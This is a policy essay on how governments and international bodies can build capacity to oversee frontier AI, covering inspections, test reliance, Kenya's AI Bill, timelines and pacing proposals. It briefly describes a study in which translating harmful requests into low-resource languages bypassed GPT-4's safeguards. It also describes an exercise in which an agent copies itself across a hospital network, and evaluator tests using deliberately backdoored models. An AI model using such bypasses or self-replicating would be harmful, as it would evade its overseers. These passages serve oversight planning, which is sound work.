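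Such an agency need not be expensive. The IAEA spends about €160 million a year on verification, or roughly €570,000 for each of its 280 inspectors, including laboratories, equipment and analysts. At that rate, an AI agency with 50 inspectors would cost about €29 million a year, less than half of UK AISI's budget.

An AI agency may also be able to persuade countries to allow inspections by offering them computing power or models in return. Many countries accepted nuclear inspections in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology, and access to AI was the most widely shared interest among countries at the first Dialogue. But technology supplied for peaceful purposes can be misused. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

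Technical obstacles are more serious. The IAEA tracks physical material and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody can name an equivalent quantity for AI. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough substitute, and any threshold based on it soon goes out of date. Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

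Inspectors could still count advanced chips, because few companies make them and large training projects need many of them. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing without learning a company's secrets, and the methods for this are experimental. Inspection could therefore work first for large training projects, and would be much weaker against a small group running a stolen model.

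A new agency would also take a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened in July 1957. Countries did not begin to accept inspection of all their nuclear material until 1972. If governments proposed an AI agency in January 2027 and kept to the same timetable, it would open in the summer of 2030 and begin comprehensive inspections in 2045. A crisis could speed this up, as Chernobyl sped up agreement on accident warnings, but governments would have to agree to much more in an inspection treaty.

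An expert group advising the UN Secretary-General considered an international AI agency in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) but did not recommend one at that stage. The group thought governments might need a body with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but emphasised cooperation and developing countries' access to AI more than inspections.

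### The case for building on existing bodies

Existing institutions can start sooner than new ones because they already have staff and need no new treaty. The network of evaluation institutes could agree on common tests, share results before a model's release and warn countries that have no institute. UK AISI and the American testing centre have already assessed a Chinese model together. The OECD could collect incident reports directly from governments instead of relying on news reports.

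The network leaves out China and most developing countries, and its members depend largely on companies' goodwill for access. It can also lose much of its value if one important member changes course. When the American centre stopped publishing some of its results in 2026, no other member had any right to object.

Giving one existing body all five jobs would cause different problems depending on the body. The UN has the widest membership but little technical expertise. The evaluation institutes have that expertise, but few countries are members. They would do better to divide the work, so that the institutes supply test results to the UN panel and the panel explains them to governments that have no testers of their own. The institutes would have to share enough detail for the panel to judge the results for itself.

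Robert Trager and colleagues suggest a compromise in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. Participating countries would refuse to import AI products from countries that failed certification, and could stop exporting chips and other essential supplies to them. National regulators would continue to inspect the companies, so foreign inspectors would need less access to secret models.

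Certification would work well against a country that needs foreign markets or chips, just as Thailand's airlines needed permission to fly abroad. It would put less pressure on the United States, which has a large domestic market and controls much of the supply of advanced chips. The auditors would also need to look beyond laws and organisation charts, because a country could otherwise pass with an AI regulator that had no engineers.

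ICAO's audits began with the United States acting alone. In 1992 its aviation regulator started checking whether foreign regulators met international standards, and restricted airlines from countries whose regulators did not. ICAO introduced voluntary audits a few years later and made them compulsory in 1999. The European Union could try something similar by publishing its conditions for relying on another country's tests of AI models. Developers that wanted to avoid repeating those tests in Europe would then have a reason to ask their own governments for a competent regulator.

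## How governments with few specialists can build capacity

Most governments have no frontier AI developer in their country and employ few people who could test a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues note that these governments cannot tax or license the companies that build the models they have to govern. Their regulators mainly encounter AI in imported products that score loan applicants, read X-rays, tutor pupils or answer voters' questions.

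*The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Latif, 2026) gives the example of a Kenyan hospital with an AI diagnostic tool. The developer may have trained the model in the United States and adapted it in Ireland. A cloud company in the Netherlands delivers it to a Kenyan technology firm, which supplies the hospital. If the tool misreads a scan, Kenyan officials can question the hospital and the local firm, but not the company that chose the training data and so determined which patients the tool works for.

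The European Union can make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of selling there. A country that supplies a thousandth of a developer's revenue has less leverage, because the developer could stop selling there. Such a government has several other options.

| Option | What it needs to work |
|---|---|
| Relying on another country's tests | The full test report, proof that the product is the same version, and someone who can read the report |
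| Regional pooling | Common standards, reliable funding and trust in the neighbours' staff |
| Joint testing | Access to the model, and local-language speakers who know the subject |
| Training civil servants | Jobs in which they use the training, and pay that keeps them |
| Local research centres | Steady money that does not come from the companies they study |
| Conditions in public purchasing | Standard contract terms and a buyer who is willing to walk away |

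### How medicines regulators build on each other's work

Small medicines regulators have long faced a similar problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes an approach called reliance, in which a regulator gives significant weight to a trusted agency's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it.

Under one procedure, WHO can share confidential reports on a product it has already assessed with a national regulator, if the manufacturer agrees. The regulator confirms that the product is the same one WHO assessed, considers any local differences and aims to decide within 90 days. It does not have to repeat the laboratory work, but it still needs staff who can understand the reports.

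Neighbouring countries can also share the work. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines together. Experts from one country lead each review, and experts from another check it. All the regulators then discuss the result before each makes its own decision. A permanent regional body takes longer to build. African governments adopted a treaty to create an African Medicines Agency in 2019, and the agency appointed its first director general in 2025.

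Governments that rely on another regulator's review still need local evidence. In 2015 the European medicines regulator gave a favourable opinion on a malaria vaccine intended for Africa. WHO then wanted to know whether ordinary clinics could deliver all four doses, and whether some possible safety problems were real. Pilot programmes began in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi in 2019 and reached more than 800,000 children. WHO recommended wider use in 2021, six years after the European opinion. The pilots provided evidence that the European reviewers could not, but most African children had to wait for the vaccine.

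### Which AI tests work in another country

A vaccine has the same ingredients in every country, but an AI product may be used in different languages, with different patients and under different laws, even if it runs on the same model.

| Question | How far a foreign test helps | What to check locally |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model carry out a cyberattack? | A great deal | Which local networks have the weaknesses it exploits |
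| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Partly | Whether it also refuses them in local languages |
| Does it read X-rays accurately? | Partly | Results for local patients and older machines |
| Does it score loan applicants fairly? | Very little | Whether it penalises people for where they live |
| Does it tell voters how to vote? | Very little | Local dates, polling places and identity rules |

The loan question is a concern in Kenya, where mobile lenders already use algorithms to decide who can borrow. Latif points out that a Nairobi address correlates with race and income, so a system that uses addresses could discriminate without any information about race.

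Safeguards can also fail when a request is in another language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. An attacker who could try several of these languages got around the safeguards for 79 percent of the requests, compared with less than 1 percent in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, but an English-only test of a new one would not show whether the problem remains.

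A local test need not be expensive. Suppose a supplier reports that its medical chatbot misses 2 percent of emergencies in English. Two Kenyan nurses could write 300 emergency cases in Swahili in ten working days, at 15 each per day. If the chatbot missed 24 of them, or 8 percent, the true rate would probably lie between 5 and 12 percent. That result would justify delaying the purchase, even if nobody at the hospital could explain the failures.

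Governments can share this work too. In 2025 the international network of evaluation institutes, which includes Kenya, tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Local speakers contributed knowledge that the larger institutes lacked, so the smaller members gave help as well as receiving it.

Relying on a trusted institute's tests is riskier for AI than for medicines in three ways. A developer can update its model after the test, so the importing country needs to know which version it is getting. The institute may also stop publishing, as the American testing centre partly did in 2026. Finally, Schwab and colleagues report an argument that a developer can give European customers full safety documents while offering much less elsewhere. A small regulator should therefore get a written right to those documents.

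### Using public purchasing

Governments can use public purchasing to gain rights to information and testing without passing a new law. A health ministry could refuse to buy a diagnostic tool unless the supplier shares its test results, allows local testing, gives notice of updates and reports serious errors. The supplier would have to obtain some of this from the company that made the model, so the ministry could get information from a developer that the regulator cannot compel to provide it.

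One hospital has little bargaining power, but Kenya's 47 county governments run most of the country's public hospitals and could agree on the same terms. Neighbouring countries could also buy together, as Latin American and Caribbean countries have done for vaccines since the late 1970s. Purchasing conditions would not affect products that governments do not buy, such as a lending app or a chatbot that voters use on their own phones.

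### Programmes that offer help

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, helps governments assess their readiness for AI. Its method covers laws, society, the economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure. More than 70 countries had started or finished an assessment by 2025. Kenya's found gaps in the protection of human rights, according to *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya’s Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*, a commentary from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. A government can complete an assessment without hiring any inspectors, so the number of countries taking part doesn't measure how much capacity they have built.

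UNESCO also works with the bodies that supervise AI. It first worked with the Dutch digital infrastructure authority, using EU funding, to help European authorities prepare for the AI Act. In 2025 it launched a worldwide network of supervisors. A small regulator could ask other members about a product that causes problems abroad, if members share cases as well as general advice.

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, trains Asian officials in AI risks and policy. Attendance is the easiest result of such courses to count, but it would be more useful to know how many of the officials still work on AI a year later, and whether they have changed a contract or questioned a supplier's evidence. Okolo and Raji describe how higher salaries and better equipment draw AI specialists to richer countries, so training people without creating jobs for them may mostly help foreign employers.

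The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose first edition covered 138 countries in 2024. According to CIPIT, Kenya scored 8.79 out of 100 overall and 6.03 for human rights. Such scores can embarrass a government into acting, but they do not show which specialist it should hire first.

The largest proposal is a UN fund for AI capacity in developing countries. Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion in February 2026. Divided equally among 130 countries, that would give each a single payment of about $23 million. Most of it would go to computing, data and skills in general. If 5 percent went to oversight, each country would get about $1.2 million for it, enough to pay a small team for a few years but not to keep it permanently. The target does not commit any government to contribute, and Guterres leaves office at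 the end of 2026.

Other AI funding has come faster. Current AI, a partnership for AI projects in the public interest, started in February 2025 with $400 million in pledges towards a goal of $2.5 billion. Its backers include the French government, charities and technology companies such as Google. But Current AI mainly supports open data and tools, so it does not replace a fund for regulators.

### Kenya's AI Bill

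Kenya, a country with few specialists, is trying to create an AI regulator. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in February 2026, would set up an independent AI Commissioner. The table is based on the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026).

| Body | Duties | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI Commissioner's office | Sort systems by risk, audit them, investigate complaints, issue fines, keep a public register, run supervised trials and teach the public about AI | A commissioner, deputies and other staff; no number given, and qualifications left to later regulations |
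| Advisory committee | Advise on risks, research and jobs | Officials and outside experts, who must meet at least four times a year |
| Existing regulators | Carry out any powers the Commissioner delegates to them | Their own |
| Responsible minister | Write detailed rules and review the law every three years | The ministry's own |

The office could inspect premises, demand information and summon witnesses. Its money would come from the National Assembly, donations and its own earnings. A state pay commission would advise on salaries. The Commissioner would chair their own advisory committee, which makes it a weak check.

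Latif calls the funding "entirely inadequate" for so many duties. Kenya's data protection office, which opened in November 2020, is the best guide to what those duties might cost. It began with only 11 million shillings (about $100,000), according to The Standard's *Data Commissioner laments Sh11m budget*. By the 2024/25 financial year it had 860 million shillings (about $6.7 million) and was opening regional offices.

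That year the data protection office received 2,071 complaints and resolved 1,988 of them. It hired 12 people and carried out 46 audits or inspections. These are the office's own figures, from the annual report published with the *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* by Kenya's Office of the Auditor-General. The office missed its target of 50 audits partly because some private organisations could not afford the auditors it had approved. It also listed the loss of staff to industry as a major risk.

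The AI Bill counts systems in health care, education, farming, finance, security, employment and public administration as high-risk. If Kenya had 500 such systems and the new office matched the data protection office's 46 audits a year, auditing each system once would take almost 11 years. The office would have to focus its audits on the most dangerous systems and leave many of the others to existing regulators.

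The Bill allows this but does not explain how to do it. Latif notes that the Bill has no procedure for settling disputes between the AI Commissioner and, for example, the communications regulator. It also gives no financial regulator a seat on the advisory committee, although finance uses AI more than any other part of Kenya's economy.

CIPIT asks whether an existing body such as the data protection office could do the job. That office already has investigators, lawyers and a way for the public to complain. But the law it enforces covers only personal data, so it could not deal with every faulty diagnosis or unsafe machine. It also lacks funding for 3.675 billion (29 percent) of the 12.64 billion shillings its plans are expected to cost, according to Vellum's *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy*. The office's first commissioner is due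 to leave in late 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), so a new one would have to take on both jobs at once.

*Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Senate's technology committee rejected the Bill in October because it found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Offenders could be fined up to 5 million shillings, about $39,000, and also imprisoned for up to two years. The maximum fine could ruin a small Kenyan company, but a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about a minute. In any case, according to Latif, the Bill would place no duties on the foreign makers of the underlying models.

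In December the Senate committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the AI bill until Kenya has a national AI policy (Whitehead (2026), *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The government had begun work on that policy in November 2025. Waiting may produce a better law, but the data protection office needed more than four years to reach its present size. Kenya could use the time to train a few specialists within existing regulators, because their skills would be useful under any version of the law.

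### Whose priorities capacity-building serves

Critics worry that outside help teaches governments to copy their donors. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines a widely used method for scoring countries' cybersecurity capacity. Donors and governments have applied it more than 120 times in over 85 countries, and the scores influence how donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Assessors hold workshops with officials, companies and campaign groups, so they learn which laws and agencies exist but little about whether these help ordinary people. For instance, a domestic worker in Amman may not know that her employer's camera is streaming video of her to a phone, or where to complain, even though Jordan has a data protection law.

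Albayaydh and Flechais draw on experience of carrying out these assessments and on research in Jordanian homes. Their main evidence concerns cybersecurity and privacy, but scores for AI may be no more reliable. They cite a comparison of seven AI readiness indexes that found only weak agreement. A government that tries to raise its score could improve only what one index measures.

Company money can have a similar effect. A developer that trains officials has more reason to teach them how to use its products than how to find faults in those products or negotiate a lower price.

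Whether an idea solves a local problem matters more than where it comes from. According to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026), Kenya's Bill borrows heavily from the EU's AI Act, which seems to support the critics. But Latif's main complaint is that the Bill left out the European rules on general-purpose models, which matter a great deal to a country that imports such models. Latif also recommends a Canadian-style register of government AI systems.

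Governments can also set their own priorities. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's non-binding 2024 AI strategy gives more weight than the EU's AI law to environmental damage, unemployment and the loss of local knowledge. A regulator that refused foreign help would still not be independent if its staff then had to rely on suppliers' sales material.

Donors could reduce the problem by letting the receiving government choose the project and paying local researchers and inspectors instead of visiting consultants. Albayaydh and Flechais suggest that existing assessments also include cheap measures of what households experience. Counting the complaints a regulator resolves would be a start, but it would miss people who, like the worker in Amman, do not know they can complain.

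## What to build first over the next ten years

Kenya's data protection office took more than four years to reach its present size, and every government that wants to oversee AI faces some wait like this. The wait is the total time needed to pass a law, set up an organisation, hire staff and let them learn the work. Governments can shorten it by doing some of these steps at once, for example by hiring while parliament debates the law.

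### How long Britain and the EU took

The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, the minister Viscount Camrose later told Parliament. The government modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce and gave it similar freedom to act, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce needed no new law and had a chair, Ian Hogarth, by June. By the end of October, its research team had 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI, Hogarth (2023) reported.

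In February 2024 the taskforce, by then called the AI Safety Institute, had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. That May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced the institute's first published results, which came from tests of models that were already public.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That draft had no rules on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added during the negotiations.

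| Stage | British taskforce | EU rules on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Legislate | None needed | 39 months, to August 2024 |
| Set up and hire | About 10 months, to February 2024 | 24 months, to August 2026 |
| Learn | About two more years before Claude Mythos put the team to the test | Still under way: no evaluation of a model in the first four months |
| Total | 10 months to the first tests, 3 years to a team that had coped with a surprise | 63 months to enforcement powers |

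The two totals measure different things. Britain has testers who cannot compel anyone, while the EU has legal powers that its small staff has barely used. A government that wants both could start with the testing team and legislate while building it, instead of spending five years on a law and then looking for engineers. Three years may also overstate how long Britain needed, since its team might have coped with a model like Mythos sooner if one had appeared.

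### A simple model of the gap

Suppose a government starts building after a delay of s years and the capacity takes L years to build. Companies widely deploy a dangerous new kind of AI T years from now. The public then goes without working oversight for this many years:

gap = max(0, s + L − T)

If the capacity is ready before the deployment, the gap is zero.

In this example, a government needs three years to build oversight capacity, and the deployment comes in two years with a probability of 40 percent, in four years with 35 percent, or in eight years with 25 percent. A government that starts now is ready in year three. It is one year late in the earliest case and on time in the others, so its expected delay is 0.4 years. A government that waits two years is ready in year five. It is three years late in the earliest case and one year late in the middle case, so its expected delay is 1.55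 years, or 1.15 years longer than if it had started now.

Starting now also means paying for two extra years in which the staff may have nothing urgent to do. Those years would cost $168 million, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of $84 million a year for a fully equipped American centre. For comparison, suppose that each year of widespread use brings a 5 percent chance of an accident costing $20 billion, and that a working overseer would prevent one such accident in five. Each year without a working overseer then costs $200 million on average, and starting now avoids $230 million of damage.

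All these inputs are invented, and changing them can reverse the answer. The extra cost is $168 million in every row.

| Change to the example | Years of gap avoided by starting now | Damage avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | $230M | Start now |
| The overseer prevents one accident in ten | 1.15 | $115M | Wait |
| Probabilities of 10, 20 and 70 percent | 0.4 | $80M | Wait |
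| The same late dates, but the accident costs $100 billion | 0.4 | $400M | Start now |
| Probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 percent | 1.55 | $310M | Start now |
| Lead time of 1 year | 0.4 | $80M | Wait |
| Lead time of 5.25 years, as for the EU's powers | 1.5 | $300M | Start now |
| The danger has already arrived (T = 0) | 2 | $400M | Start now |

Governments and international organisations should start with whatever takes longest to build, even if nobody needs it soon. They can wait longer to start on something that takes only a year to set up. The quality of the overseer matters just as much as timing, because starting early on a body that prevents few accidents mostly wastes money. The possible size of the worst accident, which nobody can estimate well, can outweigh everything else.

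Models could already complete simulated attacks on whole networks in April 2026, so the arrival date of this capability is no longer uncertain. Each year of delay in starting to build oversight of AI cyberattacks adds a full year to the gap between the capability and its oversight, however long that oversight takes to build.

The model leaves out some benefits and costs of starting early. A half-built team gives some protection, and staff can practise on existing AI systems before a crisis. But the tests they write may be out of date when the crisis comes.

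### How wrong the expected dates have been

Everything else in the calculation depends on when dangerous AI will arrive, and forecasters have recently been poor at predicting that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

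| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that models complete with 80% reliability | Most forecasters expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| A famous unsolved problem in mathematics | The median AI researcher expected AI to solve one in about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
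| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were too slow on several points, partly, he says, because he doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. Progress in AI capabilities has therefore surprised people much more than AI's economic effects have. This favours building teams to test frontier models before expanding every sector regulator, although some industries will adopt AI faster than others.

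Eighteen months is a short record, and the next errors could go the other way. But a planner who had trusted the superforecasters would have started too late, so it seems reasonable to give early dates more weight than a typical forecast does. Replacing one confident date with another would be a mistake, because the late dates determine how much money a government wastes if it builds too much.

### Amodei's plan for a law

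In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI now moves much faster than political institutions, which he compares to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for slower improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed in November with an outline for American legislation.

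Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) compares this arrangement to bank supervision. The government could block a release, or even training inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process".

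The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend this period. The wait would slow "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors.

Placing evaluators inside companies would be fairly cheap. If five developers each had six, the 30 posts would cost about $14 million a year at the Institute for Progress's full rate of $456,000 each. But 30 is nearly as many people as the American testing centre can afford in total, and they would need the skills that are hardest to hire. To use a power to block training, the government would also need lawyers, a written standard and evidence that a judge can follow, because a company that has paid for months of computing will go to court.

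The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, broadly supports the testing, the evaluators and the power to block. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring risk is so immature. Using its model, the group estimates that a 60–90 day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain.

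In the gap model, slowing AI down increases T, which helps as much as reducing L by the same amount. A delay of two to five months is useful to a government that is nearly ready, but it covers little of a three-year lead time. Lifland would go much further, pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. That would gain more time if it worked, but it would need China's agreement and ways of checking compliance that do not exist yet.

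### Tools for slowing down later

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees asked for work on such tools. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for coordination later, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not call for a pause.

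The letter doesn't list the tools or estimate their cost. They would probably include ways to confirm what a data centre is doing, secure methods of sharing test results and a procedure for deciding when to slow down. Governments could begin the research through grants, without new laws. But developing the tools would take up only part of the lead time, because countries would still have to agree to use them. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence and signed the letter, warned that a badly designed scheme could make matters worse.

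### Reserve teams and powers that start at a threshold

A reserve team consists of experts who normally work elsewhere but have agreed to help in an emergency. Training 20 people from universities and other agencies for ten days a year each would take 200 working days, slightly less than one full-time post. The government would need to complete their security clearances, check their financial interests and agree terms with their employers in advance.

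The Institute for Progress says the American centre could already borrow staff from universities and other agencies, but considers such measures piecemeal and too small for even its limited version. Reservists also need somebody to direct them, so they can help a permanent team through a busy month but cannot replace it.

Governments can also prepare without acting too soon by passing laws whose powers take effect only when a model reaches a set level of ability. Under part of Amodei's plan, companies could not train or deploy a model above certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive could support the same law, since those who expect it late would expect the powers to stay unused for years.

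Such a law saves only the time needed to legislate. If a three-year lead time consists of 18 months of lawmaking and 18 months of hiring and learning, the hiring and learning still begin when the threshold is crossed, unless the staff are already in place. Someone must also detect that the threshold has been crossed. A cheap test could miss it, and a company would have a reason to dispute the result. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of how dangerous a particular model is.

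| Proposal | New law | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Only to make it compulsory | A national testing centre |
| Evaluators inside companies | To cover every developer; Anthropic has begun voluntarily | About 30 for five developers, on the assumption above |
| Power to block release or training | Yes | Testers, lawyers and officials who can defend a decision |
| Waiting period | Yes | A few experts to decide which models are much more capable |
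| Tools for pacing | Not for the research | Specialists in chips, security and verification |
| Reserve team and exercises | Usually not | A small permanent staff and about 20 reservists |
| Powers that start at a threshold | Yes | Testers who can detect the crossing, and enforcement staff on call |

### The first year

In 2027, governments should do what needs no new law. They can hire testers, decide which agencies get early access to new models, set up a duty desk for incidents and recruit a reserve. The United States could approve the $27 million that the White House has requested for its testing centre. The Institute for Progress suggests paying for a rapid expansion from the Commerce Department's fund for one-off expenses, which is typically tens of millions of dollars a year. The fund would suit secure rooms and test software better than salaries.

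New American powers may take longer. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected President Trump to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate on safety. If Cohen is right, new legal powers cannot begin for at least two years, until the next president takes office in January 2029. Congress could draft and debate a bill in the meantime, so that less work remains when a law becomes possible.

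The EU already has powers to oversee AI, so it should fill the posts it has advertised and carry out one complete evaluation of a model, even if there is no emergency. It is better to discover problems, such as having no agreed way to store a company's secrets, in a routine case than in an emergency. Smaller countries could train a few specialists within existing regulators and sign agreements to receive other institutes' test results.

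All governments should also begin the slowest projects. An inspection treaty may not be ready before the 2030s, but research on verification and talks about common incident reports can start now.

### Years two to four

Between 2028 and 2030, governments without legal powers to oversee AI should seek rights to test models, see company records and receive incident reports. Evaluators could start working inside all frontier developers, and governments could use what the evaluators learn to write the rules for blocking a model. The power to block should come with an urgent procedure as well as an ordinary one, because a year-long court case would be too slow to stop a model that is already spreading.

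This is also the time to give testing centres multi-year budgets and to place more AI specialists with the regulators of medicine, finance and energy. Compulsory audits begin in Illinois in January 2028, and by 2030 governments will know whether these audits find real problems. Governments could then expand auditing or replace it.

The dates in this plan should be defaults that officials can change as the evidence changes. If testers find a dangerous new ability sooner than expected, governments should bring these measures forward.

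### Years five to ten

From 2031 to 2036, governments could add measures that depend on better science or wider agreement: licences for the most capable models, international checks on large training projects, and certification of each other's regulators. Licensing makes sense only if tests can justify refusing a licence. If they still can't, customers would take a licence to mean that a model was safe when nobody knew whether it was.

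Governments should also close or merge offices they have not needed. An office that has handled few cases in five years could become part of another regulator, while its staff remain in the reserve.

Skilled testers, a right of access, incident reports and a practised emergency plan are useful on almost any timetable. They would help whether a crisis came suddenly in 2027 or accidents accumulated slowly until 2036. Detailed thresholds and large licensing departments are a riskier choice, because they are valuable only if the danger takes the expected form.

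### Exercises and response times

A government can test its capacity by holding exercises. American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise with local authorities every two years. In an AI exercise, officials might learn at six on a Friday evening that a company's agent has entered a hospital network and is copying itself. They would have to find someone at the company, decide who is in charge, get access to the model and advise other hospitals.

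Timing real events is even better, since staff cannot prepare for them specially. The targets in this table are suggestions.

| What to time | In 2026 | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| From a major model's release to access for the agencies that need it | Weeks or more for the US agency that protects critical infrastructure | One day |
| From the company's report of a serious incident to the head of government's office | 9 days in Australia | The same day |
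| From an accident in a government laboratory to the restart of most tests | About two months at UK AISI | One week, with a backup laboratory |

Evaluators should be tested on accuracy as well as speed, because a fast answer may be wrong. An outside team could train a small model to have a hidden dangerous habit, mix it with several harmless models and give them all to the evaluators. If the evaluators found the habit in only two of ten such trials, ministers would know not to rely on an evaluation that found no problems. Because an agency will usually pass a test it sets itself, independent organisers should design the exercise and publish at least the main scores.

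Exercises are of little use unless someone acts on the results. In 2016 Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that it was not ready for a severe one. The government had not carried out many of the recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. Each AI exercise should end with a list of problems to fix, someone responsible for each and a date for repeating the exercise.

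### Objections to building early

The EU's AI Act supports the worry that early institutions lock in the wrong rules. The EU started before almost anyone else, yet its first draft left out general-purpose models, which now take up much of its attention, and it has since postponed the rules on high-risk systems. But the EU could add general-purpose models because the Act was still under negotiation. Governments can keep more of this flexibility by writing access rights and duties into law and leaving test methods to guidance that experts revise every year. Rules that expire unless parliament renews them would also help, although companies could lobby against renewal.

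Agencies may also look for new work to justify their budgets, and they can easily find a comparison that supports a budget of almost any size. For example, the Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its testing centre if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does. That is ten times what the institute thinks the centre needs. A legislature should therefore tie growth to measured tasks, such as the number of models tested and response times, and pay for emergencies from a reserve fund that does not become part of the regular budget.

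Critics suspect that strict rules would suit the largest companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that the head of the leading company should not decide how fast everyone develops it. Compliance does cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $2 million audit would take 4 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, and 0.01 percent for one that earns $20 billion.

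Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which avoids most of this problem. The waiting period might even hurt the leader most, since competitors could catch up while it waited. But Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and on the copying of American models, and both would protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. Legislators can accept good ideas from a company, but people with no financial stake in it should set the thresholds and define "frontier".

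A government could also misuse the power to block AI models, for instance to punish a company that had criticised it or to suppress political answers. But American officials restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 without an AI law, so refusing to pass one would not deny them this power. Without a law, companies would have no published standard and no clear way to appeal.

A new law could still make abuse worse by extending the blocking power to cover training inside companies. To limit that risk, one body could test the model and another could decide whether to block it. The government would have to publish its reasons, and the order would lapse after, say, 30 days unless a court extended it. These limits would delay some justified orders, and they work only if the government obeys the courts. State law offers a further check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the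 Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and to leave companies liable for harm caused by their negligence. People could then sue a developer even if a federal agency favoured it or failed to act.
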